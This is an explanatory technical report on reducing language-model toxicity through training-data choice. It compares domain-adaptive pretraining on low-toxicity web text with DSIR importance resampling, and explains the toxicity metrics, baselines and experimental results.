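# Selecting training data to reduce language-model toxicity: importance resampling and domain-adaptive pretraining compared

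## Toxicity scores, training stages and ways of choosing text

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, which contains many insults, slurs and threats that the model can reproduce. In this literature, toxicity means rude, disrespectful, threatening or hateful language, and in practice whatever a given scorer or rater marks as such. One way to reduce a model's toxicity is to change the text it trains on.

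This report compares two methods of using training data to reduce a language model's toxicity. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains an existing model further on text from one chosen domain, in this case non-toxic text. Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR) draws documents from a large collection, choosing those that resemble a sample of the wanted text. DAPT is a stage of training, while DSIR is a way of choosing text, and comparing them only makes sense once that difference is clear.

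### How a model learns, and when its text can be chosen

Language models are trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure treats toxic text the same as any other text, so if a slur follows certain words often enough, the model learns to give it a high probability after those words.

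The same probabilities give the standard measure of how well a model predicts text that it has not trained on. For a held-out text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 18 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

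Developers train language models in stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models, gives the scale for a current system. Pretraining taught the largest of the six to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Midtraining continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text. Post-training then combined fine-tuning on demonstrations of good behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a checker scores the outcome, and training favours the actions that succeeded.

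Continued pretraining comes between the first and last training stages and is further next-word training of a pretrained model on new text. DAPT is continued pretraining on text from a single domain. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) distinguish midtraining, which keeps some general text in the mix, from continued pretraining, which typically switches entirely to the new text. In their tests on code and mathematics, with models of 70 and 160 million parameters, keeping some general text gave better results in the domain and less forgetting of general text than switching entirely. DAPT usually switches entirely, so forgetting is a risk.

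Developers can select text at any of these stages, but the conditions differ. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts Common Crawl, a web archive often used for pretraining, at around 250 billion pages. When the candidate pool (the text a method selects from) is that large, methods that spend much computation on each document are impractical. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to allow them. Timing also affects what selection can achieve. Filtering before pretraining keeps toxic text out of the model's training data, while DAPT has to work on a model that has already learned from it. Developers now often act both before and after pretraining. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexually explicit and other not-safe-for-work content out of the pretraining text, followed by a separate round of safety training.

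### What a toxicity score measures

Most of the experiments rely on the Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw plans to close the service on December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). The API gives a short text a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more usually counts as toxic. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, but toxicity research mostly uses the general score.

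Researchers disagree about how to read that number. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) treated it as a probability of toxicity, on the grounds that Jigsaw had calibrated its model. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial set of texts, half toxic and half not, so that a score of 0.7 doesn't correspond to any frequency, severity or level of agreement in real writing. They also point out that the definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion, whereas the annotation scheme let raters mark a comment for either one. The service also scores each text in isolation, without information about who is speaking to whom, so a reclaimed slur between friends can score high and politely worded bigotry can score low.

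The score still has some use. Gehman and colleagues checked it against their own judgment on 100 web documents and found 88% agreement, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. The GPT-2 figures are more relevant because detoxification experiments score machine-written text. Human readers also differ in what they call toxic, so they provide no single standard for calibrating the score. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people with past experience of harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

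Toxicity is also easy to confuse with harmful compliance, which means a chat model helping with a harmful request. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts an answer as harmful compliance if it gives usable assistance toward the harmful goal, even if it also includes warnings or refusal phrases. Polite instructions for stealing someone's identity meet that test. A model can also be toxic while refusing a request, for example by including an insult.

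Benchmarks sometimes confuse toxic language with compliance with harmful requests. In one test, the *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a test suite for the EU's AI Act, gives models plainly harmful instructions, scores their replies with a toxicity classifier, and reports one minus the average toxicity. A model that politely explained how to commit identity theft could score very well. For the same reason, a fall in toxicity after DAPT or DSIR is not in itself evidence that a model will refuse harmful instructions.

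### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

The standard test of toxic generation comes from the same paper by Gehman and colleagues. They started from the OpenWebText Corpus, about 8 million English documents that Reddit users had linked to, and split it into sentences. They kept those between 64 and 1,024 characters long and scored each with Perspective. Then they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal bands of toxicity (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on), dropped non-English text, and cut each remaining sentence in half. They used the first half as the prompt, kept the second as the natural continuation, and scored the two separately.

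The result is about 100,000 prompts, of which 21,744 are toxic. Fewer than half are toxic, even though half of the sampled sentences scored 0.5 or more, because a sentence's toxicity is usually in only one of its halves, and often the model isn't shown that half. Gehman and colleagues deliberately oversampled toxic sentences, so the set is far from an ordinary sample of the web. Only 2.1% of the documents in the corpus score 0.5 or more. Results on these prompts can rank models, but they don't estimate how often a user would meet toxic text in daily use.

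To test a model, the experimenter has it write 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and scores them all. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, then over $N$ prompts

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \max_{j} s_{ij} \ge 0.5\,\}$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. An invented example illustrates both measures, using three prompts with four continuations each instead of 25.

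| Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.52 | yes |
| B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.44 | no |
| C | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.78 | yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.52 + 0.44 + 0.78) / 3 = 0.58. Toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67. Suppose the second continuation of prompt A had scored 0.48 instead of 0.52, a difference no reader would notice. Expected maximum toxicity would fall only to 0.57, but toxicity probability would halve to 0.33. With 100,000 prompts, one such case has almost no effect on the average, but a small shift in the scorer's whole scale still affects toxicity probability because it moves many prompts across the 0.5 threshold at once.

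Both metrics describe a model's worst output out of several. In the table, only 3 of the 12 continuations reach 0.5. The gap between the toxicity probability and the share of toxic continuations is much wider for GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts (and 0.88 on toxic ones). Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one continuation per prompt with GPT-2, and about 4.2% of those following non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. The two figures are compatible. If every prompt carried the same 4.2% risk, 25 attempts would yield at least one toxic continuation for $1 - 0.958^{25}$, or 66%, of prompts. The measured 48% is lower, as expected if the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, though the two teams also scored their texts years apart, which may explain some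 of the difference.

Results are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of continuations. Without any prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 generations and 0.65 over 100. The same metric name can also mean different things in different papers. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) uses "toxicity probability" for the average score over a model's outputs, expressed as a percentage. For the invented table, this definition gives 29%, while the original gives 67%.

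### A rule for choosing and a stage for training

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) named domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They took RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns by filling in missing words, and trained it further on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or product reviews. DAPT specifies when and how the extra training happens, but not how to find the text. The researchers simply picked a suitable source for each domain.

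DSIR is a method for choosing training text. In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) give each document in the pool an importance weight, which is the probability of its features under the target distribution (the wanted kind of text) divided by their probability under the pool. They then sample documents in proportion to those weights. A developer can use the selected text at any stage of training. Xie and colleagues used it both to continue training RoBERTa, which was in effect DAPT on text chosen by DSIR, and to train new models from scratch.

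So the real contest is between selection rules. Albalak and colleagues describe every such rule as a utility function, which gives each document a value, plus a mechanism that turns values into choices, and the rules that matter here fit that scheme well:

- An expert's choice of domain gives full value to everything from a trusted source and none to the rest.
- Lowest-toxicity selection values a document by how low its toxicity score is and keeps the best-scoring ones. Gehman and colleagues kept the lowest 2% of OpenWebText, some 150,000 documents.
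- Resemblance to a target, as in DSIR, uses the importance weight as the value and makes a weighted random draw.
- Random selection gives every document the same value.

Lowest-toxicity selection relies on a toxicity scorer, so it repeats the scorer's mistakes. If the same scorer also evaluates the trained model, which Hartmann and colleagues complain has been common, the results won't show those mistakes. DSIR needs only a sample of good text, not a toxicity scorer, but it lowers toxicity only to the extent that the sample and the chosen features capture what makes text toxic.

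### Why every result needs a random baseline and a price

Extra training changes a model whatever the text. Random selection, which draws the same number of documents at random from the same pool, shows how much of the change comes from the training alone. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, which tested classification rather than toxicity, RoBERTa scored an average of 82.2 on eight tasks (the score is F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms). Continued pretraining raised the average to 82.6 with random text, 83.5 with expert-chosen text and 83.8 with DSIR. About a quarter of DSIR's 1.6-point gain therefore came from the extra training rather than from its method of selection. DSIR's lead over the expert's choice was only 0.3 points, and the expert's text came from different sources than the pool that DSIR searched.

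Comparison with a random subset of the same size can show that a selection method had no measurable effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on a fine-tuning set of 15,607 examples, chosen from a pool of 62,562 for the structure of their reasoning. The model trained on them averaged 69.5, the same as with the full pool, but training on 15,607 random examples gave 69.0, a difference within the noise.

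Random selection is hard to beat partly because it covers the pool evenly. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) found that it often matched or beat five ways of picking the most difficult examples for fine-tuning two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They grouped the training examples into clusters and measured how much each selection's distribution across clusters differed from that of the whole set. Accuracy tended to be lower when the difference was larger, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They did not study toxicity, but the same concern applies to selecting the least toxic 2% of the web, which is also a narrow sample and may well contain little argument, slang or dialogue.

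The baseline must also be the same size as the selected set. *LAMDAS* (2025) found that continued pretraining on a random subset of a code corpus beat training on all of it, apparently because the shorter run made the model forget less of its ordinary language. A small selected set may therefore beat the full pool only because it is small.

Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic, about twice the share in OpenWebText. Further training on a *random* part of OpenWebText might therefore lower GPT-2's toxicity somewhat without any selection, which is another reason to compare selected text with random text in toxicity research.

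A model that answered every prompt with only full stops would get an excellent toxicity score, so a fall in toxicity means little without a measure of what else the model lost. The usual measure is perplexity on held-out text. The choice of text matters because a model adapted to polite writing should predict abusive writing less well, which is not really a defect. Gehman and colleagues therefore reported perplexity on both general web text and its non-toxic part. On the general text, perplexity rose from 18.04 to 18.57 after DAPT on non-toxic documents.

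Perplexity is an average over many tokens, though, so it can hide the loss of a particular skill, and task accuracy should be reported with it. Gururangan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to a deliberately irrelevant domain for each task. After training on computer science papers, RoBERTa's score at spotting extremely partisan news articles dropped from 86.6 to 76.4. That test had only 65 articles, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but training on an irrelevant domain also lowered the score by 2.5 points on a much larger test about chemicals and proteins.

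## Continued pretraining of GPT-2 on its least toxic web text

DAPT was developed to improve a model's performance in specialist fields, not to reduce toxicity. Gururangan and colleagues tested whether a model pretrained on broad text still gains from further training on one field. They gave RoBERTa a single pass over each of four collections, which ran from 2.1 to 8.1 billion tokens, and then fine-tuned each resulting model on labelled tasks from the same field. The score rose from 63.0 to 75.4 on classifying why one computer science paper cites another, but stayed at 93.9 on sorting news stories by topic. News shares much of its vocabulary with RoBERTa's original training text and computer science papers share far less, so Gururangan and colleagues expected DAPT to help most when the new domain differs most from the original one.

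By that reasoning, non-toxic web text looks like a poor candidate for DAPT, because GPT-2 had already trained on millions of web pages, nearly all of them non-toxic, and more polite web prose teaches it little that is new. DAPT is used here to make one part of what the model has already learned more probable and the rest less probable. The training objective has no term for toxicity, and the training data includes no examples of what to avoid. Toxicity falls only because probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the words in polite documents lowers the probability of other words.

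### The experiment and its mirror image

Gehman and colleagues used the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText as non-toxic training text, leaving out any document that had supplied a test prompt. The highest Perspective score in this set was 0.032. They also took the most toxic 2%, with scores from 0.497 to 0.991, and drew a random sample of about the same size.

Gehman and colleagues then trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for three passes over the chosen documents. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), who repeated the method in *DExperts*, reported that the non-toxic set had 63 million tokens, less than a thirtieth of the smallest collection that Gururangan and colleagues used. The results below include the other methods that Gehman and colleagues tried.

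| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, no prompt | Same, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Same, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| DAPT on non-toxic text | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| DAPT on toxic text | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
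| Attribute tokens | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Word filter | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

DAPT on non-toxic text roughly halved the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts. For 59% of toxic prompts, the model still produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25. That is a large improvement, but the model is far from safe.

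The run on toxic text serves as a control. It used the same model, the same training settings and almost the same number of documents, but toxicity rose sharply. So the content of the text matters, and the fall after non-toxic DAPT can't be a side effect of extra training on any text. Gehman and colleagues did not train on a plain random sample, so we don't know how much of the fall random text would have produced.

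Even DAPT on non-toxic documents made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting non-toxic web text of the kind it was originally trained on, raising perplexity from 20.25 to 20.79. DAPT on toxic documents raised it by almost the same amount, to 20.78. The small increase therefore seems to come from further training on a narrow set of documents, whether or not they are toxic.

Liu and colleagues found a weaker effect on GPT-2 Large. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the same method lowered toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.360, a fall of 31%, compared with 52% for the small model. They also used a still larger GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the generated text, or how hard it was to predict. Perplexity rose from 25.45 to 31.21, so the adapted model's writing was somewhat less fluent, or at least less like GPT-2's. Other researchers have since run DAPT on models of up to 530 billion parameters.

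They trained one model on about 1.4 million online comments that no human annotator had marked as toxic. Its toxicity probability was 0.464, higher than the 0.360 of the model trained on the web documents with the lowest Perspective scores. One possible reason is that comments come from arguments, where a reply can easily turn nasty. They also used Perspective both to choose the web documents and to grade the results, which may make DAPT look more effective than it is.

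### Tags, blocked words and steering

Attribute tokens are tags that mark what kind of text follows. Gehman and colleagues put a toxic or non-toxic tag in front of each document in the random sample, continued GPT-2's pretraining on the tagged text, and then put the non-toxic tag in front of every test prompt. This lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.44, perhaps because the non-toxic tag covers so much of the text. About 2% of OpenWebText documents are toxic by the usual threshold, so even a perfectly learned tag would exclude only the most toxic 2%, whereas DAPT kept only the least toxic 2%.

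Tags can work much better under other conditions. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tagged individual sentences throughout the pretraining of a model the size of the small GPT-2. The average toxicity score of its unprompted text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining. These scores come from Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and are not comparable with Perspective scores. Tagging sentences also worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

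The run with the failed tags is also the closest thing in the experiment to a random baseline. Training on random documents with tags lowered toxicity probability by 4 points on non-toxic prompts, while training on the least toxic documents lowered it by 25. Unless the tags made toxicity worse, extra training on ordinary web text explains only a small part of DAPT's gain.

The remaining methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and alter how it selects words. The word filter sets the probability of every word on a list of profanities and slurs to zero. Toxicity probability still reached 0.81 on toxic prompts. A model can insult or threaten someone without using a listed word. Vocabulary shifting learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic text and raises the probability of the harmless ones. It did a little better than the filter on prompted text, with a toxicity probability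 of 0.80 on toxic prompts and 0.39 on non-toxic ones.

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) has the best numbers in the table. At each step, a toxicity classifier indicates which way to nudge the model's internal activations so that the next word is less likely to be toxic. It is slow, at 14 seconds per continuation against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, and for that reason Gehman and colleagues drew only ten continuations per prompt instead of 25. Fewer attempts mean fewer chances to fail. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.17 over ten attempts would become

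$$1-(1-0.17)^{25/10} \approx 0.37$$

over 25. Risk varies between prompts, which makes the true figure lower, so it lies somewhere between 0.17 and 0.37. DAPT's 0.23 falls inside that range. The PPLM run also used a larger GPT-2 and a sampling rule that allowed only the ten most probable tokens at each step. The table does not establish that PPLM beats DAPT.

Later results for PPLM vary widely. Liu and colleagues found practically no effect on GPT-2 Large (0.520 to 0.518). Welbl, Glaese and colleagues applied PPLM to a 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) and measured a drop from 0.44 to 0.25 on non-toxic prompts, but only from 0.87 to 0.76 on toxic ones.

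### Why a prompt weakens the effect

DAPT reduced toxicity probability by 73% without a prompt, by 52% on non-toxic prompts and by 33% on toxic ones. In percentage points the order reverses, with reductions of 24, 25 and 29. The orders differ because toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 attempts is toxic. When each attempt is risky, a toxic result is nearly certain, and it stays likely even after the risk per attempt has fallen substantially.

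As a rough correction, we can assume that all prompts of one kind are equally risky and calculate the risk per continuation that would produce the published figures. Without a prompt, the risk falls from 1.6% to 0.4%, a drop of 76%. It falls from 2.6% to 1.0% on non-toxic prompts (about 60%) and from 8.1% to 3.5% on toxic prompts (about 57%). DAPT still reduces risk the most, proportionally, without a prompt, but it works almost equally well on toxic and non-toxic prompts, which is not apparent from the published percentages.

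The likely reason lies in what a prompt takes out of the model's hands. If $c$ stands for the opening words of a text, the chance of toxic output is

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{toxic}\mid c)$$

With no prompt, the model generates its own opening. DAPT lowers the probability $P(c)$ of a hostile opening $c$, and it may also make the text that follows more polite. A prompt fixes $c$, so only the second effect remains. That effect should be weak after an abusive opening, because documents scoring at most 0.032 contain almost no abusive passages that could teach the model to continue politely.

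Gehman and colleagues found some evidence that GPT-2's output tends to resemble its prompt. The model was more likely to swear after prompts that contained swearing, although the correlation was modest (0.17). They also collected 1,225 prompts for which all five unmodified models they tested produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others were harmless but ended with an opening quotation mark or the first half of a stock phrase, such as "full of", after which a crude word would be very natural.

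### A looser cut-off and a toxic model used as a brake

Park and Rudzicz (2022) used these 1,225 hard prompts as their test set in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*. They scored a random third of OpenWebText for toxicity and trained separate copies of the small GPT-2 on the least toxic 2%, least toxic 5%, most toxic 5% and most toxic 2%. Their training settings were nearly the same as those of Gehman and colleagues.

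They had a use for the toxic models too. When the model they wanted to detoxify was about to choose a token, they compared its probability for each candidate with the probability from a toxic model:

$$\Delta p = p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{toxic}}$$

If the toxic model gave a token a higher probability than the original model did, they multiplied the original probability by $e^{100\,\Delta p}$. Otherwise, they did not scale it. Suppose the original model gives a token 3% and the toxic model gives it 5%. Then $\Delta p = 0.03 - 0.05 = -0.02$, and the token keeps $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of its original weight.

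The table gives the share of the hard prompts that led to toxic text.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty from model trained on most toxic 5% | Penalty from model trained on most toxic 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 38.9% | 29.5% | 32.0% |
| After DAPT on least toxic 2% | 16.5% | 9.17% | 8.76% |
| After DAPT on least toxic 5% | 11.2% | 6.09% | 5.75% |

These shares are not comparable with the toxicity probabilities of Gehman and colleagues, because the set includes only prompts on which unmodified GPT-2 had failed over 25 attempts.

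The looser cut-off, 5%, did better, with 11.2% against 16.5%. The amount of training is a simpler explanation for this than the slightly higher toxicity of the text. The 5% set was 2.5 times as large (722 megabytes against 290), and Park and Rudzicz made three passes over each set, so the model trained on it received about 2.5 times as much training. Both sets were also very mild, with average toxicity scores of 0.024 and 0.014 in a corpus that averaged 0.157. Testing this explanation would require equal-sized samples from both sets. The test would be useful because later work has tried lowest-toxicity selection with as few as 10,000 to 20,000 samples.

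Selecting text for a low general toxicity score from Perspective also lowered the model's narrower Perspective scores, though by different amounts. After DAPT on the 5% set, the share of prompts leading to insults fell by three quarters, from 31.9% to 7.92%. The share leading to threats fell from 16.8% to 6.76%, and the share leading to flirtation fell only from 27.6% to 15.8%.

The penalty reduced toxicity in every model, but used alone it was much weaker than DAPT. It also requires running a second model for every token. Park and Rudzicz did not measure perplexity or fluency, so it is unclear whether the 5.75% result came with a loss of text quality.

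### Wikipedia, novels and the contents of GPT-2's training data

Polite text helps a lot at the end of training, and CTRL-WIKI seemed to be a test of whether a model trained only on formal prose would need detoxifying at all. Gehman and colleagues described it as trained only on Wikipedia. Without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was well below that of the other models. With prompts, it was about as toxic as the rest. Its toxicity probability was 0.44 on non-toxic prompts and 0.82 on toxic ones, compared with 0.48 and 0.88 for GPT-2.

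The description is mistaken, however. CTRL-WIKI is Salesforce's CTRL model run with its Wikipedia control code, a tag naming the kind of text wanted. *BOLD* (2021), a benchmark for bias in generated text, also describes it this way. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained the model on 140 gigabytes of text that included OpenWebText, 45 Reddit communities and Amazon reviews as well as Wikipedia. The result therefore shows that a request for encyclopedic style does little once a prompt has set a different tone, but not what a model trained on Wikipedia alone would do.

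GPT-1, which was trained on books, was the most toxic of the five models when prompted, with a toxicity probability of 0.60 on non-toxic prompts. In a sample of 100,000 sentences from its training corpus, 9.1% were toxic, and the examples that Gehman and colleagues print are angry dialogue and sexual menace from fiction. Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a filtered web corpus in which only 0.6% of documents are toxic. Without a prompt, its toxicity probability was 0.16, about half of GPT-2's 0.33. On toxic prompts it was 0.87, almost the same as GPT-2's 0.88. Much like DAPT, cleaner pretraining text reduced toxicity far less when there was a prompt.

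GPT-2's training data was more toxic than its designers probably intended. OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit communities, yet 4.3% of the documents (roughly 340,000) were still toxic. That is twice the share in OpenWebText, an open imitation of the same corpus, which had roughly 170,000 toxic documents. The two collections overlap by about 29%, so GPT-2 had probably already trained on some of the documents that DAPT used.

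Some of the toxic text came from recognisable sources. Reddit users had shared at least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, or 3%, in communities that Reddit later banned or quarantined, and these documents were more toxic than the rest. News sites rated poorly for factual reliability also carried more toxic documents, but the correlation between reliability and toxicity was only −0.35. A developer selecting text by its source's reputation would therefore remove some of the toxic material but miss a good deal of it.

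### Whether a model can forget

Gehman and colleagues ask whether a language model can ever fully forget the toxic part of its pretraining. They offer two possible reasons why so much toxicity remains after DAPT, but tested neither. The model may have memorised toxic passages, or toxic examples may affect it more strongly during training and so be harder to unlearn. A third possible reason is the shortage of abusive openings in the DAPT text, which would leave toxic continuations in place even if the model had no special memory for them.

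Korbak and colleagues compared training models to behave well from the start with correcting them later. Some of their models trained on tagged sentences throughout, and others switched to tagged sentences after half or nine tenths of an ordinary pretraining run. The models that switched remained more toxic than those trained on tagged sentences throughout, and the gap was wider for the later switch. This is consistent with prevention working better than correction, but the models that switched also saw less tagged text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from that of amount. Even the shortest correction used about 300 million tokens, nearly five times the size of the DAPT set.

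More recent work on other detoxification methods suggests that a model can score lower on toxicity without having forgotten anything. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, report that models trained to prefer non-toxic continuations still have detectable traces of toxicity in their internal activations, and that a little further training can bring the toxic output back. Unlearning toxicity may also require different methods from unlearning facts. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), a training objective designed to erase hazardous knowledge lowered toxicity by only 2 to 3%, while one aimed at the pattern of activations associated with toxic text lowered it by 6 to 24%. Neither team tested DAPT, which is less direct than either method because it never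 shows the model the toxic text it is supposed to forget.

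## How DSIR selects documents by importance resampling

DSIR compares how often words occur in a sample of wanted text and in the candidate pool, and is more likely to select documents whose words are relatively more common in the wanted text. Gehman and colleagues instead chose text for DAPT by its toxicity score.

Importance resampling is an older statistical technique for turning a sample from one distribution into an approximate sample from another. The two probabilities that make up each importance weight are hard to estimate for text. Nearly every web document is unique, so counting copies of a document can't show how probable it would be in, say, an encyclopedia. Xie and colleagues instead reduce each document to a list of counts and estimate probabilities for those counts.

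### From words to weights

The program converts a document to lower case and lists each word and each pair of neighbouring words. A hash function, which always gives the same number for the same input, then assigns each entry to one of 10,000 buckets. "Alice is eating" has five entries, three words and two pairs. If the hash function sends them to buckets 1, 3, 3, 2 and 0, then buckets 0 to 3 have counts of 1, 1, 1 and 2. Here "is" and "eating" share a bucket, so the counts don't distinguish them. Such collisions are routine because there are only 10,000 buckets for millions of possible word pairs, and a slur will usually share its bucket with harmless phrases.

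The next step is to count how often each bucket occurs in the target sample and in a sample of the pool. For the target, the estimated frequency of bucket $j$ is

$$\hat p_j = \frac{\text{entries in bucket } j}{\text{entries in all buckets}}$$

and $\hat q_j$ is the same quantity for the pool. DSIR treats the entries of a document as independent draws from these frequencies. For a document with counts $z_1, \dots, z_{10000}$, the importance weight is therefore

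$$w(z) = \prod_{j=1}^{10000}\left(\frac{\hat p_j}{\hat q_j}\right)^{z_j} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \log w(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{10000} z_j \log\frac{\hat p_j}{\hat q_j}$$

An invented example with three buckets illustrates the calculation.

| Bucket | Target frequency | Pool frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A document with counts (3, 1, 0) gets a weight of $1.2^3 \times 1.0 = 1.728$. One with counts (1, 1, 2) gets $1.2 \times 1.0 \times 0.5^2 = 0.3$. Each entry in bucket 3 halves the weight, and offsetting that takes almost four entries in bucket 1. Entries in bucket 2 have no effect because they are equally common in both kinds of text.

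A document's length also affects its weight, because every extra entry multiplies the weight again. If both documents were ten times as long with the same proportions, their weights would be about 237 and 0.000006. Among documents with the pool's own proportions, one with counts (5, 3, 2) gets a weight of 0.62, but one with counts (50, 30, 20) gets only 0.0087, so a typical long document is far less likely to be chosen than a typical short one. Xie and colleagues largely avoided this problem by cutting their pool into chunks of 128 words before weighting them.

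By the same arithmetic, DSIR is probably an imprecise way to remove toxic text. A chunk of 128 words has 255 entries. Suppose one of them is a slur ten times rarer in the target than in the pool, which cuts the chunk's weight to a tenth. If the ratios of the other 254 entries are on average 0.9% higher, they cancel this effect. Matching the target's subject and style can therefore easily offset one slur, though it is much less likely to offset abuse throughout a chunk.

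### What word counts leave out

Some toxic sentences have the same counts as harmless ones, so DSIR must give them the same weight, whatever the target. For example, "Nurses are heroes and thieves are scum and that is that" and "Nurses are scum and thieves are heroes and that is that" contain the same words and the same neighbouring pairs. DSIR can distinguish a writer who uses an insult from one who quotes it to object only through the surrounding vocabulary. It also can't detect shouting in capitals, because the program converts everything to lower case.

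Xie and colleagues acknowledge that these features capture only superficial overlap between texts. They tried replacing the counts with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a neural network that place texts with similar meanings close together. Selecting with embeddings beat random selection but did worse than word counts (81.40 against 82.30 on a set of language tasks). They describe it as a preliminary attempt, and estimating a probability ratio over 384 continuous dimensions is harder than counting. Using embeddings also takes much more computation, because a neural network has to process the whole pool.

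The main advantage of the simple features is speed. In one test, DSIR took 4.5 hours on a single machine with 96 processor cores to select 100 million documents from *The Pile*, an 800-gigabyte collection of web pages, papers, books and code. Computing the weights took nearly all of that time, while estimating the frequencies took one minute and drawing the sample took six.

### Drawing documents at random

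The weights only determine how likely each document is to be chosen. On the first draw, document $i$ has probability

$$P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{n} w_n}$$

The program then removes the chosen document and draws again from the rest, until it has $k$ documents. Doing this literally for 100 million documents would be slow. A mathematical shortcut, the Gumbel top-$k$ trick, produces the same result in one pass. For each document, the program draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes

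$$s_i = \log w_i + g_i, \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

DSIR selects the $k$ documents with the highest $s_i$. For the two short documents in the example, the log weights are 0.547 and −1.204. If the random terms are 0.2 and 2.1, the scores are 0.75 and 0.90, so the document with the lower weight ranks higher. Over many repetitions with $k=1$, it would be selected 15% of the time, which is its share of the total weight.

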